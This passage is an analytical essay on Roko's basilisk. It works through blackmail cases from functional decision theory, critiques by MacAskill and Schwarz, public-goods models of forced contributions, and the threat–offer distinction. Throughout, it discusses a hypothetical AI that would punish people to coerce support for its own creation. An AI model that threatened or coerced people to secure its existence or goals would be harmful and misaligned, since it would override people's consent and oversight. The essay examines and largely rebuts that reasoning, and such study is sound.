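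The friend has only the writer's word for what the AI wants, so instead of asking for money, the writer could just as well say that it wants him to quit his job or stop funding AI research. Someone else could send a second letter on behalf of a rival AI that punishes anyone who paid for the first AI. If the friend finds both letters equally believable, paying the first writer $3,000 makes him no safer.

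## Whether giving in invites the threat

If the friend in Burgess's story pays the $3,000, the swindler learns that describing a vengeful machine works, and will probably write again. The journalist David Auerbach applied the same reasoning to the basilisk in a 2014 article for Slate. He wrote that an AI would blackmail you if it saw that blackmail would get you to help it. If he was right, qR depends partly on whether the donors are the kind of people who would give in to blackmail.

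Yudkowsky thinks that people should refuse to give in even if a future AI could predict them and would be able and willing to punish them. *Roko's basilisk* quotes his claim that, under his decision theories, rational agents should "ignore blackmail threats (and meta-blackmail threats and so on)".

### Refusing with the letter in hand

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explain the reasoning with a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program to publish it, which would cost each of them $1 million. Once she starts the program, it stops only if the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She would like the money but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Her predictions are perfect. When the program starts,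 the victim receives a letter explaining all this.

An agent who follows causal decision theory reads the letter and sees a choice between losing $1,000 and losing $1 million, so they pay. An evidential agent, who picks whichever act would be the best news, pays too. The blackmailer can predict this, so she knows it is safe to threaten them. Both agents would have been better off if they were disposed to refuse, and if they had the chance before she made her prediction, both would pay for a way to bind themselves to refusing.

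Functional decision theory has the agent ask which output of their own decision procedure would lead to the best result. The procedure affects more than the agent's own act, because the blackmailer also has to work out what it recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares call their functional agent Fiona, and she reasons as follows:

1. If my procedure recommends paying, the blackmailer foresees it and starts the program, and I lose $1,000.
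2. If my procedure recommends refusing, she foresees that too and never starts it, and I lose nothing.
3. Refusing has the better result, so I refuse.

Fiona would reason this way and refuse even with the letter in her hand. Because a perfect predictor sends letters only to people who will pay, she never gets one. Refusing after a letter arrives seems absurd, since the program is already running and refusing will cost her $1 million. But if she planned to give in once a letter arrived, the blackmailer would foresee that and send one.

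Causal agents also refuse some demands. In another of the paper's cases, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay. An evidential agent pays, because among people who receive this letter, only those who pay are free of termites. But paying doesn't remove termites, so causal and functional agents both keep their money. A donor would make the evidential agent's mistake by giving money just to feel reassured, if the gift had no effect on what the AI would do.

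### Threats that rely on an old copy

An agent that commits to refusing threats must do so in time. The retro-blackmail problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows what can happen when it commits too late. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI's original code and can release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The cautious researcher will release the virus only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI knows this and can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides.

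If the AI were going to rewrite itself so that it could never pay, the researcher could tell from the old code and would leave it alone. But an AI that follows causal decision theory would not rewrite itself. It reasons that the researcher is studying a copy, and that nothing it does now can change what the copy would do. If the copy would rewrite itself, no virus is coming and the AI has no need to do the same. If the copy would not, the virus is coming, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The copy reasons the same way, so the researcher releases the virus and collects the money. If the AI were certain that the copy would not rewrite itself, it would even pay $49 million to stop anyone from fixing this weakness.

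An AI that follows a logical decision theory assumes that the copy will reach the same conclusion it does, because they reason in the same way. If the AI rewrites itself, the copy does too, and the researcher sees that a threat would fail.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* separates two ideas. In the first, the agent chooses a whole policy in advance, covering everything it might observe, and then sticks to it. This is enough to defeat ordinary blackmail. To defeat retro-blackmail, the agent must also treat its own decision and the copy's as a single choice. According to the paper, nobody had yet found a fully satisfactory way to state this second idea mathematically.

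A donor's position is somewhat like that of the AI with the old copy. A future AI would have to judge donors from what they left behind, such as emails and old blog posts. Someone who has already written anxiously about the basilisk may think it is too late to become a person who refuses. According to causal decision theory, a decision made now cannot alter that record. A functional decision theorist would reply that the AI would use the record to infer the person's final decision, which the person has not made yet.

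### How accurate the threatener has to be

Real predictors make mistakes, and a person who always refuses suffers the full harm whenever a blackmailer wrongly expects them to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that if this happens to 0.09% of those who refuse, refusing costs Fiona an average of $900. Paying costs her $1,000, so she still refuses. They say she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but this looks like a slip for 0.11%, because at 0.011% refusing would cost her only $110 on average.

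More generally, let D be the demand and H the harm to someone who refuses it. Let tP be the chance that the blackmailer threatens a person who would pay, and tR the chance that she threatens a person who would not. Before anyone knows whether a threat is coming, a policy of always paying has an average cost of tP·D, and a policy of always refusing has an average cost of tR·H. Refusing is cheaper if

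tR / tP < D / H

The table assumes that the threatener never misses anyone who would give in, so tP is 1. The last two rows use the running example, in which the AI's punishment is as bad as losing $1 billion.

| Case | Demand | Harm | Refusing is cheaper if tR is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Retro-blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 2 in 3 |
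| An AI that demands $10,000 | $10,000 | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| An AI that demands a whole disposable income | $40,000 | $1 billion | 4 in 100,000 |

In retro-blackmail, refusing would still be the better policy even if the researcher were wrong about more than half of the AIs that would refuse. The basilisk threatens something far worse in proportion to what it asks for, so refusing would be the better policy only if the basilisk were much better at recognising people who would refuse. If the researcher or the basilisk also overlooked half of those who would give in, the highest error rate at which refusing is still better would be halved.

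The limit of 1 in 100,000 is also the selfish donor's break-even point in the original calculation, so people with a policy of refusing still need to do that calculation. Their policy gives them a reason to expect a low qR, because an AI gains nothing by threatening people who will not respond. But they still have to ask how an AI might come to punish someone who was never going to donate.

### One rule for many people

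The blackmailer in Fiona's story has one victim and can make a separate decision about her. Roko's AI would have many possible victims and might adopt one rule for all of them. Suppose that 1,000 people know of the threat, and that the AI gains by punishing refusers if at least 100 people would give in. One person's refusal then changes the AI's rule only if exactly 99 of the others would give in. In every other case, the AI does the same thing whatever this person decides, so someone who refuses may be punished because enough other people would give in.

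Functional decision theory gives a partial answer to this. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten people who would each have to spend $1,000 to reach a polling booth, and who will receive $1 million only if all ten vote. If they all follow causal decision theory and know this about each other, they stay home unless they expect the others to vote. Agents who follow functional decision theory vote, because each knows that the other nine reason the same way and will reach the same conclusion. People who refuse threats for the same reasons can likewise treat their refusals as one decision. But if 900 of the 1,000 refuse together and the other 100 are simply afraid, the AI still gains by punishing refusers.

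In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that a predictor might not study anyone's reasoning and might know only that Scots tend to make one choice and the English another. He argues that, on the most natural reading, functional decision theory treats this link as merely statistical and recommends the same choice as causal decision theory. An AI that knew only how frightened people usually behave would be this kind of predictor, and a donor could not change the AI's policy by resolving to refuse.

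A blackmailer could also take advantage of this by starting her program against everybody, without predicting who will pay. Then tR and tP are both 1, so their ratio is 1, far above 1 in 1,000, and Fiona pays. Fiona could refuse these blackmailers as well, in the hope that fewer people would become blackmailers. Each side then does better if it commits first and the other has to adapt, which LessWrong users call a commitment race.

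In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky thought the solution was an "obvious equilibrium" in which people make every acausal trade that benefits them and ignore all acausal blackmail. He acknowledged that nobody had proved this formally. LessWrong users later listed the problem of defining an equilibrium without blackmail as still unsolved.

### Demands for more than a fair share

Yudkowsky has also suggested how to avoid losing a commitment race. He used the ultimatum game, in which two players can share $10 if they agree on how to split it and otherwise get nothing. Suppose you think $5 each is fair, but the other player insists on $6. If you always give in, people will learn to demand more, but if you always refuse, you lose $4 whenever somebody asks for a dollar too much.

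His rule is to accept the $6 demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. If you accepted with a probability of exactly 5/6, the other player would get $5 on average, the same as if they had asked for a fair share. Because you accept slightly less often, asking for $6 leaves them slightly worse off. The same calculation works for larger demands.

| Their demand | Accept with a probability just under | Their average, at most | Your average, at most |
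|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 5/6 | $5 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 5/8 | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 5/9 | $5 | $0.56 |

This rule loses you money whenever somebody makes an unfair demand, but nobody can profit from making one. Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help the other player, because your odds of accepting depend only on how much they demand.

The right probability of paying is the fair amount divided by the demand. Roko's AI offers the donor nothing in return for the money, and its threat would leave refusers worse off than if it had never existed. The fair amount for such a threat is zero, so the probability of paying should also be zero. Some donors may think they owe a share of their income, say $4,000 out of $40,000, to the effort to reduce existential risk. They can give that $4,000 and ignore the rest of the demand. They don't have to apply the rule by handing over the whole $40,000 with a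 probability of just under one in ten, because they aren't limited to accepting or rejecting, as players in the ultimatum game are.

Yudkowsky treats threats like the basilisk's as worse than ordinary hard bargaining. He calls an agent a utility function inverter if it pressures others by threatening to bring about whatever they least want. He thinks sane agents should oppose such threats because they would not want to live in a world where these were a normal part of negotiation. He adds that they should do so without making the same kind of threat in return.

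### Whether refusing is rational

Causal decision theorists can agree that people who refuse threats receive fewer of them, but they deny that this is a reason to refuse a threat that has already arrived. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks you to imagine that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and that you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. You will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage anybody else. He thinks you should obviously pay. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed, but Schwarz objects that you are already being blackmailed and refusing can't change that.

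Schwarz's blackmailer is extremely reliable but not perfect, and the example depends on the error rate. If ruin would cost you $1 million, functional decision theory recommends refusing to pay the $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one in a million people who would refuse. At higher error rates, both theories recommend paying. So they disagree only about someone who has had the extraordinarily bad luck of being threatened by mistake.

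Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from premises that the other accepts. Whether paying or refusing does better depends on which people are compared. Among people who have received the letter in mechanical blackmail, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1 million. Among everyone the blackmailer might have threatened, those who would refuse do better on average if she makes few enough mistakes.

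MacAskill makes the same objection with a more extreme case. You have to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying she expected you to take the right box. Nobody else is alive in the universe, so nobody will ever respond to what you do. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box. MacAskill argues that if you know the result of each choice for certain, you should choose the better result.

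Before the prediction is made, taking the left box is a much better policy than taking the right one. If your life is worth $10 million to you, the risk of a mistake costs you far less than a trillionth of a cent, and you save $100. The policy looks terrible only to someone who can already see the bomb. In the comments, Abram Demski argued that anyone who describes such a problem should also explain how people get into it, and then judge a policy by its results across all of them. Another commenter pointed out that we aren't told what the simulated person saw. If they saw no bomb, someone who does see one knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and should take the right box even under updateless decision theory.

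MacAskill would treat what to do and what kind of person to be as separate questions, and he thinks causal decision theory can answer both. It can be right to pay a blackmailer once the threat has been made, and also better to be someone who would refuse. Schwarz suggests that a person's values could give the same protection against blackmail. If you are too proud to submit, paying also hurts your pride, so refusing can be the best choice even if you follow causal decision theory. In mechanical blackmail, though, your pride would have to be worth more than $999,000 to you.

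Schwarz also doubts that functional decision theory is well defined. To decide whether to pay, Fiona has to imagine that a mathematical procedure gives a different answer from the one it really gives. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement, so she could conclude that the blackmailer would leave her alone, or the opposite. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no general method for working out what would follow. MacAskill therefore calls the theory a "promissory note". Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, but The Journal of Philosophy later published a defence of the theory by Soares and Benjamin Levinstein. LessWrong users were still arguing about the theory in the summer of 2026.

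Roko's donors can decide before philosophers settle this dispute. The critics' examples are persuasive because the letter has already arrived or the bomb is in plain view. No donor has received such a letter, and none knows that any AI will ever punish anyone, so a causal decision theorist has no reason to tell them simply to donate. They should calculate whether donating is worthwhile by treating the chance of punishment as a fixed number, which the earlier objections suggest is very small.

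The theory that the AI follows matters as well as the donor's.

| | The AI follows causal decision theory | The AI follows a logical decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| **The donor follows causal decision theory** | The AI has no reason to punish, because the donor has already chosen | The threat might work |
| **The donor follows a logical decision theory** | The AI has no reason to punish, because the donor has already chosen | The donor refuses, so the AI gains nothing by threatening |

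The donor is exposed to the threat in only one of the four cases, and even there the AI would have to overcome the problems of prediction and bluffing. The result in the bottom right cell is less certain than it looks, because it depends on the AI being able to tell who would refuse and not applying one rule to everybody.

Another of Schwarz's examples bears on the AI's reasoning. Someone is deciding whether to have a child and knows that having one would make them miserable. They believe that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, they might never have been born, so it advises them to have the child. Schwarz finds this absurd, because the person already exists. An AI that punished refusers to make its own existence more likely would be reasoning in much the same way, so anyone who agrees with Schwarz should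 think it was making a mistake. This is only limited reassurance, because an AI could still make that mistake.

### What a donor should do with a threat they ignore

Ignoring a threat means acting as one would have acted without it. The donor sets the threat term in the sum to zero, which leaves w·Δp·V − c. Someone with a w of 1/40 values the benefit to others at $20,000, so they would have given the $10,000 anyway and should still give it, while someone with a w of 1/160 values it at $5,000 and should still keep the money. Neither should give more because the AI demands everything they have.

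If people stop giving because they resent the threat, it has still changed what they do, and they have given up something they thought worth $10,000 more than it cost. Predictable defiance also makes people easy to manipulate. An AI that wanted less money to go to friendly AI could threaten to punish anyone who did not donate, and rely on donors to stop out of spite.

People may find it hard to know what they would have done without the threat. A donor who was already giving before hearing of the basilisk can keep giving the same amount. Others could consider what they would advise a friend who had never heard of it.

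A donor who ignores the threat can still treat it as evidence about the project. That evidence is a reason to fund a different AI, and the reason would be the same if this one were going to torture strangers and leave donors alone.

Yudkowsky's advice to accept trades and ignore blackmail also requires people to tell the two apart. One way is to ask what the other side would do if it had no hope of influencing you. A shopkeeper with no hope of selling you a coat would keep it, so naming a price is an offer. An AI with humane values and no hope of influencing donors would give everyone a good future, so a plan to harm those who refuse is a threat. An AI that would otherwise have left people alone would be making an offer if it promised to reward those who helped it. A donor could judge that offer by asking how likely the AI was to exist and to keep its promise.

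### How people responded

The threat would be useful to an AI only if it changed what people do. There is better evidence that it has frightened people than that it has changed their behavior. About 9% of those who answered the question in the 2016 LessWrong survey said the threat had made them anxious, not counting those who worried about everything.

Only about half of the survey's 3,083 respondents answered this question. If everyone who skipped it had felt no anxiety, the anxious group would be under 5% of the total. The organisers tried to reach people who had moved from LessWrong to other sites, and attracted twice as many respondents as the previous survey. But people who left because the idea upset them might not have wanted to answer questions about it.

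A few people were much more than anxious, like the person at the Singularity Institute who had nightmares. When Yudkowsky removed the post, he wrote that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". *Roko's basilisk* adds that some people were seriously distressed even though they were fairly sure the idea was silly. But Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong user, thought only a few people there took it very seriously, and said that outsiders who described its victims in detail did not know any of them.

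People frightened by the threat may do something other than donate. Roko himself preferred buying a lottery ticket, and after Yudkowsky rebuked him, he deleted all his posts and comments and left the site. Other frightened readers wanted to erase their traces online. None of this would have helped create an AI, and an AI that foresaw such reactions would have had less reason to make the threat.

In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler describes uproar and anxiety on the forum, and interprets its members' thinking about the singularity as implicit religion. They expected the singularity to be a being with its own aims, although the community was openly atheist and saw religion as the opposite of the rationality it hoped to perfect. This may help to explain why the idea could upset people who did not accept the argument, just as someone can still fear hell after they stop believing in it.

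The affair also led to a real threat. *Roko's basilisk* describes a LessWrong user who was angry that Yudkowsky was deleting discussion of the idea. The user threatened to increase existential risk slightly each time he deleted a post, by emailing right-wing bloggers in the hope of making a harmful regulation more likely to pass. People on the site took the threat seriously, but Yudkowsky did not give in.

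## Whether forced contributions would leave everyone better off

Someone who refuses to pay blackmailers usually still pays taxes, even though the government also threatens to punish people who don't pay. Most people accept that threat because taxes fund roads, courts and other things they use themselves. A defender of Roko's AI could similarly argue that the threat of punishment would make people contribute to a friendly AI that would benefit them all.

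### The case for compulsion

A friendly AI that ended disease for everyone would be what economists call a public good, because it would benefit people whether or not they paid for it. Each person would therefore do best by letting the others pay. If most people free-ride like this, the project gets little money, even though they would all have gained from it.

In *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, Roko treated this conflict as a general rule. His "fundamental theorem of social science" was that the average person does not benefit from maximising average welfare. The post offered no remedy, but the threat in his next post would act as one, because anyone who refused to help would face punishment.

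Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that a large group of rational, self-interested people will not act in their common interest unless somebody coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for helping. He thought this was true even if they all agreed on the goal and how to reach it. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, gives examples of coercion, such as strikers threatening to beat up anyone who goes to work, and of reward, such as an arts fund printing its donors' names in a programme.

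Olson wrote mainly about groups that seek an economic benefit for their members, such as trade unions and cartels, and did not find his theory particularly useful for studying charities. The theory applies better to a selfish person who hopes to live to see the AI than to people who were already giving to the Singularity Institute out of concern for others.

A later commenter on Roko's post defended compulsion on similar grounds, but through "coerced altruism: taxes" rather than by the basilisk. The commenter did not want to give money away unless other people had to contribute too. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the idea to things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Each person may prefer to spend their own money on themselves, but everyone can be better off if they all switch to funding the shared cause.

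In the running example, a $10,000 gift raises the chance of a good future by 1 in 10 billion, which is worth a hundredth of a cent to the giver. If all 8 billion people gave that much and the effects simply added up, the chance would rise by 80 percentage points, and each person would get an expected benefit of $800,000 for their $10,000. Nobody could collect $80 trillion, which is most of what the world produces in a year, but governments collect taxes to fund smaller bargains of the same kind.

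### A model with 1,000 people

Suppose that 1,000 people can each contribute to a project. A contribution takes 10 units from the giver and gives 0.05 units to each of the 1,000 people, including the giver. It creates 50 units in total, but the giver gets back only 0.05 and ends up 9.95 worse off. A selfish person therefore gives nothing, whatever the others do. If everybody gave, each person would give 10, receive 50 and be 40 better off.

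Oliver writes down the condition for a selfish person to take part. The reward for helping (R) plus the punishment for refusing (N) must be greater than the cost of helping minus the person's own share of what their help achieves. In this model, that means

R + N > 10 − 0.05 = 9.95

A certain penalty of 10 is enough. If everyone believes in it, everyone pays, and nobody has to suffer it.

If the penalty is 1,000 per person and 50 people still refuse, the other 950 create 47,500 units of benefit and give up 9,500, a net gain of 38,000. The 50 refusers lose 50,000 in penalties, so the group as a whole loses 12,000. With 50 refusers, the group would break even at a penalty of 760.

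People who doubt a threat respond only to a bigger one, so a penalty of 1,000 may be needed where 10 would be enough if they believed it. The table shows how large the penalty must be at different levels of doubt, and how many people can refuse before the group loses overall, assuming the AI punishes everyone who refuses.

| Chance of punishment that people believe in | Penalty must be just over | Refusers the group can afford |
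|---|---|---|
| Certain | 9.95 | 800 |
| 1 in 10 | 99.50 | 286 |
| 1 in 100 | 995 | 38 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,950 | 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 995,000 | 0 |

If people are right to doubt the threat, the damage is much smaller. Fifty refusers who each have a 1 in 100 chance of losing 1,000 have a combined expected loss of 500, and the group still gains 37,500. The group does worst if the AI is certain to punish and hardly anyone believes it will. An AI like Roko's would be in that position, since most people who hear of it don't take it seriously.

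So far, the model includes only people whom the AI expects to pay. Suppose that another 1,000 people, who have never thought about existential risk and so face no threat, also gain 0.05 each from every contribution. The 950 contributors now create 95,000 units of benefit. Subtracting 9,500 for the contributions and 50,000 for the punishments leaves the 2,000 people with a total gain of 35,500. The total would be positive with as few as 253 bystanders. Each refuser is still worse off, gaining 47.50 from the project and losing 1,000 to the punishment.

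### What "better off" means

The claim is easiest to defend if it means that forced contributions raise total welfare. If enough bystanders benefit, the total rises however badly the refusers suffer, as long as their suffering is finite. This would satisfy someone who only wants to maximise total welfare, but it doesn't show that everyone benefits, including the refusers.

Forced contributions leave nobody worse off only if the penalty for refusing is smaller than the benefit from the project. In the model, a penalty of 20 is enough to persuade any selfish person who believes in it, and a refuser who suffered it would still be 27.50 better off than if the project had never existed. Roko's AI fails this test by a wide margin, because in the running example its punishment is a thousand times as bad as missing one's own share of the good future.

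Contributors can lose as well. In the model, they gain only if more than 200 people give. In the running example, it takes 100 million gifts to repay one giver's $10,000. If only 1,000 people knew enough to be threatened and all of them paid, each would get back ten cents. The rest of humanity would gain a great deal, but a selfish contributor would have done better if nobody had thought of the threat.

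People may also object to an arrangement that benefits them because they think nobody had the right to impose it. Payments made under threat are not evidence of agreement. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener explains in *Coercion* that coercion makes consent invalid, so a patient coerced into an operation has not agreed to it. A vote held before anyone faced a penalty would be better evidence. If Olson is right, people who all want a project may still fail to fund it, so they could unanimously vote to make themselves pay. Roko's donors never had such a vote, and Roko himself would have voted against building the AI.

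### When even full compliance is not enough

Forced contributions leave everyone better off only if each person loses less by contributing than they gain from the project. Somebody whose contribution left them unable to pay the rent might lose 60 units of welfare instead of 10, and would be worse off even if all 1,000 people paid. Demanding all disposable income makes such hardship likely. The commenter who favoured taxes thought that a duty to give away almost everything would also destroy people's reason to earn, and wanted the state to redistribute only "a tiny fraction of 100%". Another commenter recommended the religious custom of giving a tenth of one's income, which is enough to matter without making most people noticeably poorer.

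The contributors also have to live long enough to benefit. Someone who contributed in 2010 and died before anyone built the AI would have given 10 and gained nothing, unless they valued the benefits to later generations or the AI could bring them back to life.

The money also has to help. One commenter on *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* argued that money was not what limited mathematical breakthroughs, and that Yudkowsky could have done the same work at a university or alongside a day job. Wei Dai replied that a funded team working full-time was more likely to succeed than volunteers collaborating online. If only the first 200 contributions in the model did any good, each of the 1,000 people would pay 10 and receive 10, so forcing them to contribute would leave no one better off. If another project gave each person 0.06 per contribution, forcing everyone to fund this one would leave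 each of them 10 units worse off than if they had all funded the other.

Finally, forced contributions leave everyone better off only if the AI is good. Suppose people are mistaken about it and each contribution harms everyone by 0.05 units. If all 1,000 people contribute, each suffers 50 units of harm and loses another 10 by contributing. Anyone who stopped alone would save the 10 but suffer a punishment of 1,000, so the same penalty that prevents free riding can keep everyone contributing to a harmful AI.

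### The comparison with taxes

Even a willing contributor could not tell how much the basilisk would require, whereas people can look up how much tax they owe and what will happen if they don't pay it. Roko suggested that the AI might punish everyone who gave less than all their disposable income, or perhaps only the less generous half of donors.

A government can advertise a tax without endangering anyone, because people generally owe it whether or not they have read the law. But Roko's AI would spare anyone who had never heard of existential risk, so publicizing its demand exposes more people to punishment. In the model, someone who learns of the demand adds 40 to the total by paying or subtracts 1,000 by refusing, so telling more people lowers the total if more than 1 in 26 of them would refuse.

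Tax penalties are usually in some proportion to the debt, and the government can spend the fines it collects. In the running example, a person who withheld $10,000 would suffer a loss 100,000 times as large, and the punishment would raise no money for building anything.

Taxpayers can also vote for a party that promises to cut the tax, and can appeal if the tax office makes a mistake. Refusers would learn of the charge when the AI began punishing them, and the same AI would have set the demand and judged whether they had met it. Someone who had been too poor to give, or had funded a different safety group, could not appeal to an independent court. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Thomas Aquinas held for related reasons that the power to coerce should belong to the whole people or a public official rather than to private individuals, though he allowed the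 head of a household to use milder punishments.

Real taxes don't have everyone's consent either. People who lose an election still have to pay, and foreign residents often cannot vote. Many taxpayers accept this because, if taxes were voluntary, only conscientious people would pay. That is a good argument for making people pay towards public goods, but only under rules they can see and help to change.

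### A threat or an offer

In a 1969 article that shaped most later work on the subject, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing them with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. Rejecting a threat leaves a person worse off than this baseline, but rejecting an offer does not.

"Expected" can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat another person. Nozick thought that when the two baselines conflict, we should use the one the victim prefers, so the slave owner is making a threat.

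Torturing refusers would leave them worse off than either baseline. A milder AI might harm nobody but cure only the people who had helped to build it. Refusers would have died of the same diseases without the AI, so its proposal is an offer when judged against the ordinary course of events. If the AI could easily cure everyone and ought to, the proposal is a threat when judged against what ought to happen. When the two baselines conflict like this, Nozick's rule is to use the one the refusers prefer. But preferences cannot decide every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, against a broader version of the idea, that customers would prefer free electricity, but a company that cuts off people who don't pay is not coercing them.

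Nozick also required the coercer to communicate with the victim, who must find the message credible and comply partly because of it. Roko's AI sends no message, so it coerces nobody by this definition. This is a weak defense of the AI, because people who foresee the punishment and contribute to avoid it are still responding to a harm that the AI would inflict to influence them.

*Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on Nozick's article, discusses an employer who tells his workers that he will close the business if they vote for a union. He is warning them if he would close anyway and only wants them to know, but he is threatening them if he would rather stay open and has committed himself to closing to sway the vote. Roko's AI resembles the employer who commits himself, because it would have no other reason to punish. Roko's own post was a warning, because he had no control over any such AI.

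### Whether a good result excuses the threat

Most people who consider coercion wrong still think a good enough reason can justify it. Kant thought that a state may coerce people to stop them from interfering with the freedom of others. Jailing a kidnapper, for instance, restricts one person's freedom to protect another's. Someone who keeps their income has not interfered with anyone's freedom. A utilitarian would reply that this makes no difference to the people who die of diseases the AI could have cured.

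The legal scholar Mitchell Berman has argued that it is wrong to threaten to do something that it would be wrong to do. By that principle, the basilisk's threat is wrong if it is wrong to torture people for not donating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions nuclear deterrence as a possible exception, since some people think a government may threaten a nuclear attack to prevent a war even though carrying out the attack would be wrong.

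The comparison would support the basilisk if everyone obeyed it, because then nobody would be punished. But some people would refuse, and the AI could influence people who understood it only if it really would punish those who refused. Benjamin Sachs adds that making a threat tends to make the threatener more likely to carry it out.

Ambrose Lee makes a different objection, to laws that use penalties to make people do what they already have good reason to do. He thinks such laws fail to respect people as able to respond to reasons. Roko's threat applies to exactly the people who understood the reasons for giving. If those reasons were good, fundraisers could have presented them openly to donors, and any who weren't persuaded could have said why.

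### Rewarding contributors instead

In the model, a reward of 10 gives a selfish person the same incentive to help as a penalty of 10. Oliver showed that the two differ for whoever has to provide them. Everyone who helps receives the reward, so the total amount needed rises with the number of contributors. Only people who refuse are punished, so if everyone obeys the threat, no one has to carry it out. She concluded that rewards work well for projects that need a few people, and punishments for projects that need everyone, though punishments can create hostility that disrupts cooperation.

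Friendly AI research did not need contributions from everyone, since a few rich donors could have covered the Singularity Institute's whole budget in 2010. Rewards work best when only a few people need to contribute.

The table compares ways of treating the 50 refusers in the model when the other 950 people contribute. In the last row, all 1,000 people share the cost of the rewards equally.

| Treatment | Each contributor's gain | Each refuser's gain | Total |
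|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens to refusers | 37.50 | 47.50 | 38,000 |
| Refusers suffer a penalty of 20 | 37.50 | 27.50 | 37,000 |
| Refusers receive no benefit | 37.50 | 0 | 35,625 |
| Refusers suffer a penalty of 1,000 | 37.50 | −952.50 | −12,000 |
| Contributors receive a reward of 10 | 38 | 38 | 38,000 |

The reward leaves the total benefit unchanged because it only moves benefits between people, while a punishment destroys them. Excluding people who refuse to contribute wastes some of the benefit but leaves nobody worse off than if the project had never existed. It also gives everyone a strong reason to contribute, since anyone who refuses gets none of the benefit.

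Doubt also means that rewards must be larger. If people thought the promise had only a 1 in 100 chance of being kept, the reward would have to exceed 995. Paying that to all 1,000 people would take about twenty times the benefit they had created. A superintelligence that helped billions of people could afford larger rewards. In the running example, giving $1 billion to each of 1,000 contributors would take only $125 from each person's $1 million share of the good outcome.

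A punishing AI would still have some advantage over a generous one, because people can suffer far more than they can enjoy extra money. Few would value a second billion dollars as much as the first. Once people have contributed, an AI has no need to reward them, just as it has no need to punish. But a friendly AI would have less reason to break a promise of reward than to drop a threat of punishment, since keeping the promise would make people happy.

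People could also avoid relying on the AI by signing a pledge to contribute that takes effect only if 950 of them sign. Signing is safe because each signer gains at least 37.50 if the pledge takes effect and pays nothing if it doesn't. The pledge might still fail, because some people would hold out in the hope that 950 others would sign.

### The choice not to build it

Albert Burneko, in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), objects that the basilisk hides the possibility that people might decide together not to build the AI. He argues that it makes the future seem as fixed as the past, as if people could only react to it. He makes the same criticism of AI company employees who warn that AI could kill everyone and then go back to work. He thinks they want people to stop asking whether to build AI and ask only how to build it.

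He is right about many retellings. In the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, a programmer named Gilfoyle gives the basilisk as his reason for working on an AI. *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as beginning, "If the rise of an all-powerful artificial intelligence is inevitable". Without that assumption, Gilfoyle could protect himself by helping to stop anyone from building such an AI.

In the model, if all 1,000 people refuse, no AI exists to punish them. A refuser is in danger only if enough others contribute, so the threat gives people a reason to contribute only if they expect enough others to do so. Convincing everyone that the AI is inevitable can therefore help bring it about, even if they would all have preferred to stop.

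Burneko's criticism does not apply to Roko, who wrote in the comments on his post that the threat was a reason to give the AI a different goal. Burneko also exaggerates how far people who warn about AI accept it as inevitable. He notes that Jacob Coxon, one of the two engineers whose warnings prompted his article, had quit his job at Anthropic, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on superintelligence. An employee who stays may believe that humanity could stop building it but that one resignation would not be enough. Burneko also ridicules the idea that present AI systems could kill everyone, but if he were wrong, people would have even more reason to insist on a choice.

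Deciding not to build the AI also creates a free-rider problem. A company that stops gives up its profits, while its competitors benefit from the added safety and can keep building. A ban would therefore need penalties for those who broke it. Governments could make these penalties public and proportionate, with a court to hear appeals.
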